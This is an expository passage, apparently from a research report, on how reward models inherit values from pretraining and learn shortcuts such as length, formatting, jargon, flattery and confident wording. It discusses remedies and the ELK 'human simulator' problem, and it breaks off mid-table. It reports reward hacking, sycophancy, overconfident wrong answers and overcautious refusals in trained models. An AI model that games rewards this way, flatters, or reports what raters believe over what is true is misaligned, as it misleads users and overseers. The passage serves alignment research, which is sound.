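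### Reward models that prefer freedom or love

Labels barely cover some questions about values, so a reward model's answers to those questions can show what it has inherited from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built on their earlier study of ten leading reward models. In that study, they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

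The new study put 54 versions of the question to the ten models, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and scored words from two psychological dictionaries as answers. One dictionary covers agency, which concerns a person's own goals (success, freedom, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). Agency words ranked higher as answers to "the best thing" in Llama-based models, and communion words ranked higher in Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", as it should if the scores reflect values. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

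The other dictionary covers moral foundations. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only care clearly reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. A model that ranks authority words higher in both cases may just find those words more likely as answers, so this part of the evidence is less convincing.

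### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities that the small Llama and Gemma language models assign to these words. The split appeared in both the base versions and the instruction-tuned versions, from which developers usually build reward models.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. By the same algebra that leads to direct preference optimization, any model $q$ can count as the result of fine-tuning another model $p$ on a reward proportional to $\log q - \log p$. In practice this ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

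$$\tfrac12\,(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.4, the word scores 0.47. A junk token whose probability rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ scores almost nothing, even though its probability grows by a factor of 1,000 and the word's grows by a factor of 8. To check the measure, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and it recovered them.

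They then compared seven instruction-tuned Llama models with three Gemma models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference therefore isn't limited to two small models, although they checked the purely pretrained versions of only the smallest Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

### The same labels on different base models

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data would remove the difference by training their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same 77,000 preference pairs and identical settings. The gap narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families". Most of the narrowing took place in the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, after which the gap stayed roughly constant.

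Training on more data from either of two datasets reduced the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely overcome it. Reward models based on Qwen, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, still differed from both after the same amount of training. Another group's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models also showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. That group's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may also have preserved its values, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would need even more data.

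The worked model suggests how identical labels can leave such a difference. Suppose agency and communion both match every label, because the preferred answers respect the user's choices and are also kind. In one base model communion has strength 2 and agency strength 1, and in the other the strengths are reversed. As in Case A, credit is proportional to the square of the strength, so communion gets 80% in the first model and 20% in the second. Both fit the labels perfectly, but the first scores "Love" above "Freedom" and the second does the opposite. Only pairs in which agency and communion conflict can make the two models converge, and such pairs may be rare in ordinary preference data.

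These results support part of the argument for reuse. Reward training builds on values already in the pretrained network, and traces of them remain after training on tens of thousands of labels. But the argument also depends on there being one value concept for training to find. Llama and Gemma both represent freedom and love, and people value both. The two models differ in how much weight they give each one, and the labels determined this only partly and slowly.

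The evidence is limited mostly to one-word answers and two dimensions of value, and the researchers' own reward models were small. Even so, a developer who picks a base model also picks some of the values of the reward model built on it. A benchmark score may not reveal these values, since all ten models that Christian and colleagues examined ranked among the top 40 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

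## Response length and formatting as cheaper ways to fit human preferences

The length of a response often predicts whether raters choose it, though few people value length for its own sake. A reward model that favours freedom over love, or the reverse, has at least reused something people care about. Researchers have measured the influence of length better than that of any other shortcut feature.

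### From a slight imbalance to a strong one

Wang and colleagues cite a range of 56–63% for how often the chosen response is the longer one. The range comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) and covers three datasets. Only the lowest figure, for WebGPT, comes from people who compared two responses directly, in this case answers to questions. In Stack, upvotes on a technical forum decided which answer counted as chosen. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, and its instructions determined which was meant to be better.

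Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset and measured how closely its scores followed length among eight responses to the same prompt. They then trained language models to earn high scores:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
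| Share of the later gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, always choosing the longer response predicts the raters' choices only slightly better than chance. Yet length has a correlation of 0.72 with the reward model's scores, so it could account for about half of their variation.

Reinforcement learning then lengthened the average response on WebGPT from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin before and after training. Almost none of the improvement on WebGPT remained. A larger share remained on Stack, perhaps partly because responses there were already close to the maximum length. These experiments used Llama-7B, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models.

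### Why length is easy to reach

A reward model's score can depend on length, or something close to it, through a single direction in its activations. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared the final activations of five reward models on wordy and concise versions of correct answers to maths questions. Removing the average difference between the two sets of activations largely closed the gap between how often the models scored the wordy answers above a wrong one and how often they did so for the concise answers. Accuracy on the concise answers didn't fall.

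Length probably has high feature strength too. One response can easily be twice as long as another, a difference of hundreds of tokens, while an error that ruins an answer may change only one token.

Length also differs in nearly every pair, whereas many pairs contain two responses of similar quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the chosen response was longer in 58% of pairs in a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. Favouring the longer response therefore has a net balance of 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. Suppose quality differs clearly in only one pair out of five, and the value concept gets 90% of those right. Its net balance over all pairs is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1), which is also 0.16. If both features had the same strength, they would receive the same push at the start of training, and if length were stronger, it would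 receive a larger one.

Singhal and colleagues saw signs of this when they followed individual preference pairs through training. On most pairs, the scores for the two responses stayed close together, so the reward model had learned little from them. When the model confidently favoured one response, it was usually the longer one, and this preference for length caused most of its confident mistakes.

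### Two routes by which training learns a shortcut

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed when a shortcut keeps its influence however much data developers collect. They studied direct preference optimization with a log-linear policy, in which

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)\big)$$

The vector $\phi$ lists the features of a response and $\theta$ their weights. Some features determine how good the response is (subscript $c$, for causal), while others only correlate with quality in the training data (subscript $s$, for spurious). For each pair, $\Delta\phi$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. Two averages over the training distribution then determine what the policy learns:

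$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

At the start of training, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of $\mu$, so if chosen responses are longer on average, the weight on length grows from the first step.

Later steps could still reverse this, so Moya and colleagues also worked out where training ends. As long as the differences in score stay small, the total change in the weights, $\tilde\theta$, satisfies $\Sigma\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\mu$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With one causal and one spurious feature, the weight on the spurious one is

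$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The first term in the numerator is the shortcut's mean difference between chosen and rejected responses. The second comes from the shortcut's correlation with quality, which means some of the weight meant for quality leaks into the shortcut. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) calls these the mean route and the leakage route. Both depend only on the training distribution. Training on more pairs of the same kind gives more precise estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ but doesn't change their values.

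In the example with equal net balances, if $\beta = 2$ and the two features vary independently with strength 1, the formula gives length a weight of 0.14 and the value concept a weight of 0.78, because the value concept is far more reliable on the pairs where it differs. Length would still decide the four pairs in five where quality doesn't differ clearly. If this model scored a longer answer above a clearly better one, something else would have to be the cause, such as length's greater strength or an early end to training.

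Moya and colleagues prove that the shortcut's weight is generically non-zero, but it is zero when the two terms cancel. This happens in Case B of the worked model, where the value concept matches every label. Length's mean difference and its correlation with the value concept are both 0.6, so the numerator is zero. The terms also cancel if raters follow a Bradley-Terry model based only on quality, the network represents quality exactly, and the differences are small. Training then recovers the raters' weights, including zero for length. Real data seldom meet these conditions, because a network's representation of quality is imperfect and raters may react to length themselves.

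*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post that explains the theory, reports tests on networks for which the linear analysis doesn't strictly hold. When the researchers reversed the correlation between the shortcuts and quality, a small neural network got about 25% of pairs right, and its accuracy hardly changed as its training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. Price, location, star rating and amenities determined which was better, but irrelevant details such as the street number correlated with quality at 0.99 in training. The model chose correctly 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when it was absent and 64% when it was reversed. It had apparently given more weight to the relevant details than to the irrelevant ones, even though the two sets were almost interchangeable in training.

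According to the post, the theory should roughly apply to language models, partly because reweighting features a model already represents is plausibly the easiest way for training to reduce the loss. Premise 2 rests on nearly the same reasoning, which applies to length as much as to values.

### Correct answers in plain style

RM-Bench, which varies style independently of correctness, has about 1,330 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety, according to *AdaJudge* (2026). Each prompt has one correct and one incorrect response in each of three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt, which are divided into three splits.

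Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B Instruct on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a widely used preference dataset, without changing the data. The table shows its average accuracy over five runs, next to the accuracy of an imaginary model that always picks the more elaborate style:

| Split | Style of the two responses | Gemma 2 9B reward model | Style alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct one is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 100% |
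| Normal | Both have the same style | 70.6% | 50% |
| Hard | The incorrect one is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 0% |

The score on the Normal split shows that the reward model uses something connected with correctness, because style can't help it there. But a model that used only correctness would score about the same on all three splits, and this one scores below chance on the Hard split.

Log-odds give a rough idea of how much correctness and style each contribute. Correctness alone contributes 0.88, which corresponds to an accuracy of 70.6%. Easy pairs have log-odds of 1.96 and Hard pairs −0.31, so style adds about 1.1 when it favours the correct response and subtracts about 1.2 when it favours the incorrect one. Style therefore has a somewhat larger effect than correctness.

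These scores count against premise 3, the claim that reusing a pretrained concept takes a smaller change than anything else that fits the reward. If the value concept had clearly been the easiest solution, style should have had little influence. Instead, the trained model sums the two and usually follows style when they conflict. The scores describe only the trained model's choices, so we can't tell from them by which measure style was about as easy to learn as the value concept. Correctness is also only one part of what is good for a user, and a network may represent other parts more strongly.

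Gemma's reward model is not unusual. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style interfered.

### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote responses to increase one feature at a time. To add jargon, for example, it turned "exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". It then rewrote that version in plain form, so that both responses in a pair were the model's rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote decided the result.

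The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across the five features, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause there. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The imbalance for jargon is small, but it seems to have become a strong preference in the trained models, much as length did in the earlier experiments. The correlation with jargon could also come from the first route or the second, since experts may both use technical terms and give better answers.

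Results for flattery were less clear. The reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, or slightly less often, but still disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs. This can happen because two judges who each choose the flattering response half the time, independently of one another, will disagree on about half of the pairs. The language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, preferred the flattering response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

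Fein and colleagues found a similar bias toward confident wording. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the accuracy of their five reward models fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Removing a single direction reduced this bias, as it did for length, but didn't work well for flattery. Flattery may therefore be harder to learn through one simple link, though it could still be easier to learn than a full judgement of what is good for the user.

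### When longer answers are better

A preference for length can be reasonable. A user who asks about two painkillers needs the daily limits and the warning signs, which make the response longer. If length usually accompanies useful content, a reward model that judges content poorly will make fewer errors by taking length into account.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with length among short responses, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. This fits the explanation that the reward model had learned to recognise completeness, since a ten-word answer often leaves out something important and adding 100 words to a 500-word answer seldom improves it. But the same curve could arise if raters simply distrusted very short answers.

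Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model, which had learned from tens of thousands of preference labels, with a formula that ignored content and gave the highest reward at a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. Training with the formula worked about as well as training with the learned reward model. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting responses to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%.

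Even if the judges favoured long responses, that can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight responses and kept the longest, the responses averaged 141 tokens on WebGPT, and the judges preferred them only 48% of the time. Training on the length formula produced responses that were shorter, averaging 118 tokens, but did better. Without the KL penalty, the responses grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetition and other unnatural ways of adding words, so the model had to become more descriptive. If so, rewarding a shortcut can improve behaviour as long as the policy stays close to its starting point, where length and useful content still go together.

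People also like some kinds of formatting. In the isolated pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models preferred lists about as often as people did, and disagreement was lowest for this feature, at roughly 15%. The models had learned a real human preference, but that preference doesn't show that lists serve readers better than paragraphs, and it fits an approval concept at least as well as a value concept.

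This defence of length mostly doesn't apply to RM-Bench's Hard split, because extra detail doesn't make a wrong proof or a faulty program preferable to a short correct answer.

### Reward models that penalise length

Several recent reward models make the opposite mistake. Fein and colleagues used school maths questions, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. They compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, one concise (about 171 words) and one wordy (about 477). An unbiased reward model would score each correct answer above the incorrect one equally often.

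An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy, apparently because of the extra words and not the solution. Several newer models, all near the top of a standard leaderboard, did worse when the correct answer was wordy and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias.

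The leakage route offers one possible explanation. Suppose developers balance the data so that the longer response is the chosen one in exactly half of the pairs. The value concept favours the chosen response in 80% of pairs, and it agrees with length in 65% of them, because better answers still tend to be longer. With $\beta = 2$ and both features at strength 1, this gives

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{0 - 0.3 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.3^2} \approx -0.20$$

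while the value concept gets a weight of 0.66. If better answers tend to be longer and yet longer answers win only half the time, length has to count against a response once the model allows for quality. A balanced dataset can therefore still teach a reward model to use length.

Singhal and colleagues had already found something similar in 2023. When they balanced their datasets by length, the correlation between the reward model's score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, so without length it could barely predict which answer people had preferred.

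## Whether removing a shortcut makes the value concept the cheapest

Developers who remove a shortcut such as length hope that training will rely on the value concept instead. Whether it does depends on what else still fits the labels.

### How removal redistributes credit

In Case A of the worked model, the value concept had strength 1, response length had strength 3, and both matched every label. Now add confident wording, with strength 2, which also matches every label. Credit is proportional to the square of the strength:

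| Feature | Strength | Share of credit with length | Share without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value concept | 1 | 7% | 20% |
| Response length | 3 | 64% | none |
| Confident wording | 2 | 29% | 80% |

Removing length nearly triples the value concept's share of the credit, but it also nearly triples the share of confident wording, which now determines the outcome of every pair where the two conflict. The value concept gets the largest share only if it is stronger than each remaining shortcut. Even then, several weak shortcuts can outweigh it when they agree. For example, five shortcuts with strength 0.5 would together get 56% of the credit.

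These shares apply to training data without conflicts. If confident wording matched only 80% of the labels, the value concept would eventually get all the credit, as in Case B.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues tried this on a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on the scores of a Skywork reward model, minus a penalty for length:

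$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response. They did four runs of 600 steps for each value of $\lambda$. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on TriviaQA, where a model answers factual questions in its own words. For each TriviaQA answer, the model also output an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right.

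| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Training without the length penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence about where they had been in the starting model, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one shortcut shifts optimization pressure onto another. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, and a length penalty adds to the pressure against hedging because hedges take extra words.

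This explanation covers only part of the result. Stated confidence rose by 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growing gap between them comes from additional wrong answers, which dropping hedges doesn't explain. The researchers didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the change. They also didn't count refusals, which could also lower accuracy, though they think this is unlikely. The decline in accuracy is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. With the larger penalty, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

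Other experiments suggest that the next shortcut may vary. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues, who used the same kind of penalty with other models. Those models' responses still got worse late in training, in their case through overcautious refusals.

A penalty on length could also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. In their own training runs, however, the models did not become significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it.

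### Why a fixed test can miss the substitution

Developers usually check a reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as RM-Bench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can reliably tell a successful remedy from a harmful one, even if the test includes the true quality of every response.

Their proof describes a response by its length $y_1$, its confidence $y_2$ and its quality $y_3$. (The proof itself doesn't name the features.) The learned reward is $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$, and the remedy removes $y_1$. In the test set, the three features vary independently. In the starting policy's responses, each has mean 0 and variance 1, but length may be correlated with the other two. For a reward $c \cdot y$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy has average features $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the starting policy's responses. Removing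 length therefore changes average confidence by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, four starting policies give four different results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
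| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same test set and the same two reward functions, so the test scores are all the same. The remedy helps if the starting policy's longer responses tend to be worse, and does harm if they tend to be better.

The definition of substitution here is broad, because it counts any change in another shortcut. In the third row, confidence falls. It would rise, as it did in the experiment, only if longer responses from the starting policy were less confident, which is plausible if they contain more hedging. In that case, rewarding length had been holding confidence down, and the remedy ends this effect while the reward's weight on confidence stays at 1. The policy doesn't need to discover a new shortcut, because confidence already increased the reward before the remedy.

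The proof requires the test responses to have a different distribution from the starting policy's. If they come from the starting policy, developers can estimate the result by weighting each response in proportion to $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$, but this works poorly when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes. When they can't rely on this estimate, they have to train policies with and without the remedy, then measure quality and the other shortcuts in the responses. Success rules out substitution only by the shortcuts they measured.

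Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies, and none came with this evidence. In five cases, response quality fell in at least one setting, although two of these declines appeared only in the survey's own tests. Another twelve studies reported better responses after optimization but didn't track a stated list of other shortcuts. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the change in response quality. Some of the remedies may still have worked, but the studies couldn't rule out substitution.

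The survey's own tests show that a remedy can pass the usual check and still fail. One published method estimates how scores depend on length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model that picks the best of several responses compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The correction improved the picks of two models, worsened those of two and left those of one about the same. A second method, which removes a length direction from the activations, improved the picks of four models and worsened those of the fifth.

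### Pairs that are equally good

A penalty changes the reward but leaves the preference data as they were. Tie training changes the data instead. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in style, and each response counts as the chosen one half the time. Moya and colleagues analyse this method for direct preference optimization with a log-linear policy, where the loss on a tie is

$$\ell = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\tilde\theta_s \cdot d$$

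Here $d$ is the difference between the two responses in their shortcut features, $\tilde\theta_s$ is the change that training has made to the weights on those features, and $m$ is the resulting difference in implicit reward. The gradient is zero for the weights on quality, because the responses don't differ in quality. For the weights on shortcuts it is

$$\nabla_s \ell = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\, d$$

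The tanh factor is 0.76 when the model favours the longer response by $m = 2$, but 0.10 when $m = 0.2$. Once $m$ reaches 0, the tie has no further effect.

The value concept can still gain weight indirectly. As the weight on length falls, the model fits the ordinary pairs less well, and their gradient increases the weights on other features. Suppose that for every ordinary pair in Case A we add one tie in which only length varies, again using squared error. The value concept overtakes length at about $t = 0.8$ and eventually gets all the credit instead of 10%. But if confident wording is also available, adding these ties leads to the same split as removing length, with 20% for the value concept and 80% for confident wording.

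A badly chosen tie can even replace one shortcut with another. Suppose the weights on length and formatting are 1 and 0.5, and a tie pairs a long plain response with a short formatted one. The model scores the long response higher, so training on this tie alone lowers the weight on length and raises the weight on formatting until both are 0.75. If formatting varies three times as much as length, the two together then influence the score more than before. Ties work more reliably when they vary the shortcuts separately or in many combinations.

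Moya and colleagues therefore studied which ties to use. They make candidate ties by rewriting the style of a preferred response while keeping its content roughly the same. Their more exact selection method estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on shortcuts, which requires the curvature of the loss. Another method needs less computation and picks the ties with the largest $|m|$, where the model treats a difference in style as a large difference in quality. In log-linear models, neural networks and language models, these methods reduced reliance on shortcuts about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties. However, they can select only from the rewrites that developers thought to include.

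### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues kept the original preference pairs but changed how much each one counts in training. They first trained a reward model in the ordinary way and sampled many settings of the weights close to the trained one. For each training pair they then calculated

$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_{\text{pair}} - L\big]$$

across the samples, where $\phi$ is the loss on one split of RM-Bench, $\ell_{\text{pair}}$ is the loss on the training pair and $L$ is the average training loss. If the samples that fit a pair unusually well also do well on the Hard split, $\chi$ is negative for that split, and giving the pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss.

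Next they set a target of worse performance on Easy pairs, where style favours the correct answer, and better performance on Hard pairs, where it favours the wrong one. They solved for the pair weights that should produce this change and trained a new reward model with them. A second version set separate targets for each subject area. The table gives the average changes over five runs, in percentage points:

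| Test | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| RM-Bench Normal | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| RM-Bench Hard | +14.2 | +10.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | −0.4 | +1.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | −1.4 | −4.3 |

The original data evidently contained enough information to make the reward model much less dependent on style. But the results on Normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, give little sign that the model came to rely more on the value concept. Under the three-part target, the average effect of style fell from about 1.1 to 0.4 in log-odds, while the effect of correctness went from 0.88 to 0.80. If training had shifted the model's reliance from style to correctness, accuracy on Normal pairs should have risen.

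A simpler correction produces the same pattern. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested the method that subtracts the length trend from a reward model's scores, using the model FsfairX. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% on Easy pairs and rose from 50% to 80% on Hard pairs, while the overall score stayed at 71%. This method only adjusts finished scores for length, so it can't have taught the model anything about correctness. A large improvement on Hard pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has come to rely on values.

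Because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to set their target, the improvement on Hard pairs mainly shows that they can steer training towards a chosen result. Scores fell on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check. Both benchmarks are fixed tests, so neither measures how a policy trained on the new reward model would behave.

The method did help locate the source of one problem. Under the three-part target, accuracy collapsed on safety prompts the model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it with an ablation. The pair weights also worked for smaller and larger Gemma models and partly for a Llama model, which suggests that much of the bias comes from the preference data rather than a particular network.

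### Blocking a direction in the network

Developers could also try to stop a network from learning an unwanted concept while leaving the data unchanged. One method removes the part of each gradient $g$ that lies along the concept's direction $a$, a vector of length 1:

$$g' = g - (g \cdot a)\,a$$

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from an interpretability company, gives the example of a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate speech. Developers want it to learn the maths but not the style. According to the essay, simply projecting out the pirate directions fails because the model learns another way to express the style.

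The training text still contains pirate speech, so any change that makes pirate words more likely still lowers the loss. Projection blocks only changes along $a$, so the network can still use a correlated feature, such as one for old-fashioned English, or later layers can produce the words in some other way.

If developers block a direction after training, the network can't adapt, but the block may have little effect. Shinoda and colleagues identified the neurons whose activations best tracked length, bold text and three other features of style, and replaced the activations of these neurons, less than 2% of the total, with their median values. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6% in one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% in the other. The neurons that track style most closely may not be the ones that determine the score, or other neurons may carry the same information.

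Goodfire reports that other ways of changing what a model learns have worked in its experiments so far. In one, a hallucination probe supplies the reward, but it reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model. The model in training can affect the frozen copy only through the text it writes, so it can't raise its reward just by rearranging its own activations. Goodfire says that this reduced hallucinations and that the probe still worked on the trained model. These results are the company's own and concern a concept its researchers had already identified and could measure.

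### The order in which training reaches concepts

The reward model stayed fixed throughout the length-penalty experiment, so the result mostly reflects what the reward model already scored highly and how those features were related in the policy's responses. It doesn't show which concept was easiest for the policy network to learn, so it doesn't establish that a model uses length first, then confidence, and values only after developers have removed every shortcut.

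Wang and colleagues retrained the reward model on reweighted data, so their results are more relevant. Reducing the model's dependence on style left its ability to recognise correct answers almost unchanged, which counts against the idea that a reward model will rely on the value concept once length and formatting are removed as shortcuts. But the network may have represented correctness too weakly in these subjects, or the training labels may have contained too little information about it. Correctness is also only part of what people value.

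A better test would remove several shortcuts one at a time and check after each removal whether accuracy rises on response pairs matched for all of them. Accuracy should rise if reusing the value concept is the next easiest solution for gradient descent to learn. Making such pairs requires someone who can tell when two responses are equally good, and this is hardest when the raters are mistaken about what is good.

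## Concepts that fit the labels better than human values do

When raters are wrong about which response is better, the concept of human values predicts a different label from the one they give. Suppose a user asks for the daily limit of a common painkiller. One response gives the right limit and adds that it is lower for people with liver disease. The other confidently gives a limit that is too high. Most of the raters believe the higher limit is right, so they choose that response. A network that predicts what raters will choose, mistakes included, fits this pair better than one that predicts which response is actually better, and more pairs from the same raters won't change that.

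### Approval and the label process

A network pretrained on reviews, complaints and letters of thanks should already represent what people approve of. Gradient descent could then use this approval concept through a single link from one direction to the output, as it could with the value concept. The two links are about equal on most of the seven measures, but they differ in how strong the feature is and how well it fits the labels.

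The process that produces the labels involves more than raters' approval. Raters may hurry at the end of a shift, and the reward model that developers train on their choices makes errors. Pretraining text describes some of this in general terms, but it is unlikely to cover the habits of one company's raters. To represent the whole process, training would probably have to combine several existing features and build new ones.

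A better fit can pay for a longer description. Suppose the value concept matches 90% of the labels, approval 95%, and a detailed model of the label process 98%. Someone who knows what a feature predicts still needs, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits to learn each label, where $p$ is the share of labels the feature matches. This gives 0.47, 0.29 and 0.14 bits. If the value concept and approval have equally short descriptions, approval is ahead almost at once. If approval took 1,000 bits more to specify, it would make up the difference after about 5,500 pairs. A model of the label process that took another 5,000 bits would overtake approval after about 34,500. The 77,000 pairs that Christian and colleagues used would be enough for both. These figures apply to a learner that minimises description length, which gradient descent doesn't, so they don't predict when training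 would switch from one concept to another.

### Reporting what is true and predicting what people will conclude

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analyse the same choice in a case about plain facts, where an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor works out what will happen if the AI takes certain actions, then outputs the video the camera will record. Some actions would leave the camera showing a diamond after a thief had taken the real one. Developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to answer with confidence.

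One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in training as long as people are always right. If people make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistake. On the painkiller question, a direct translator would give the limit that the network represents as correct, and a human simulator would give the one the raters believe.

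Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make training select the direct translator over the human simulator even when both fit the labels perfectly. For each penalty they considered, they found a way training might still select the human simulator or a similarly bad reporter. The last row of the table comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| What developers penalise | Why this might favour the direct translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
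|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator has to specify a whole model of human reasoning. | Translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. |
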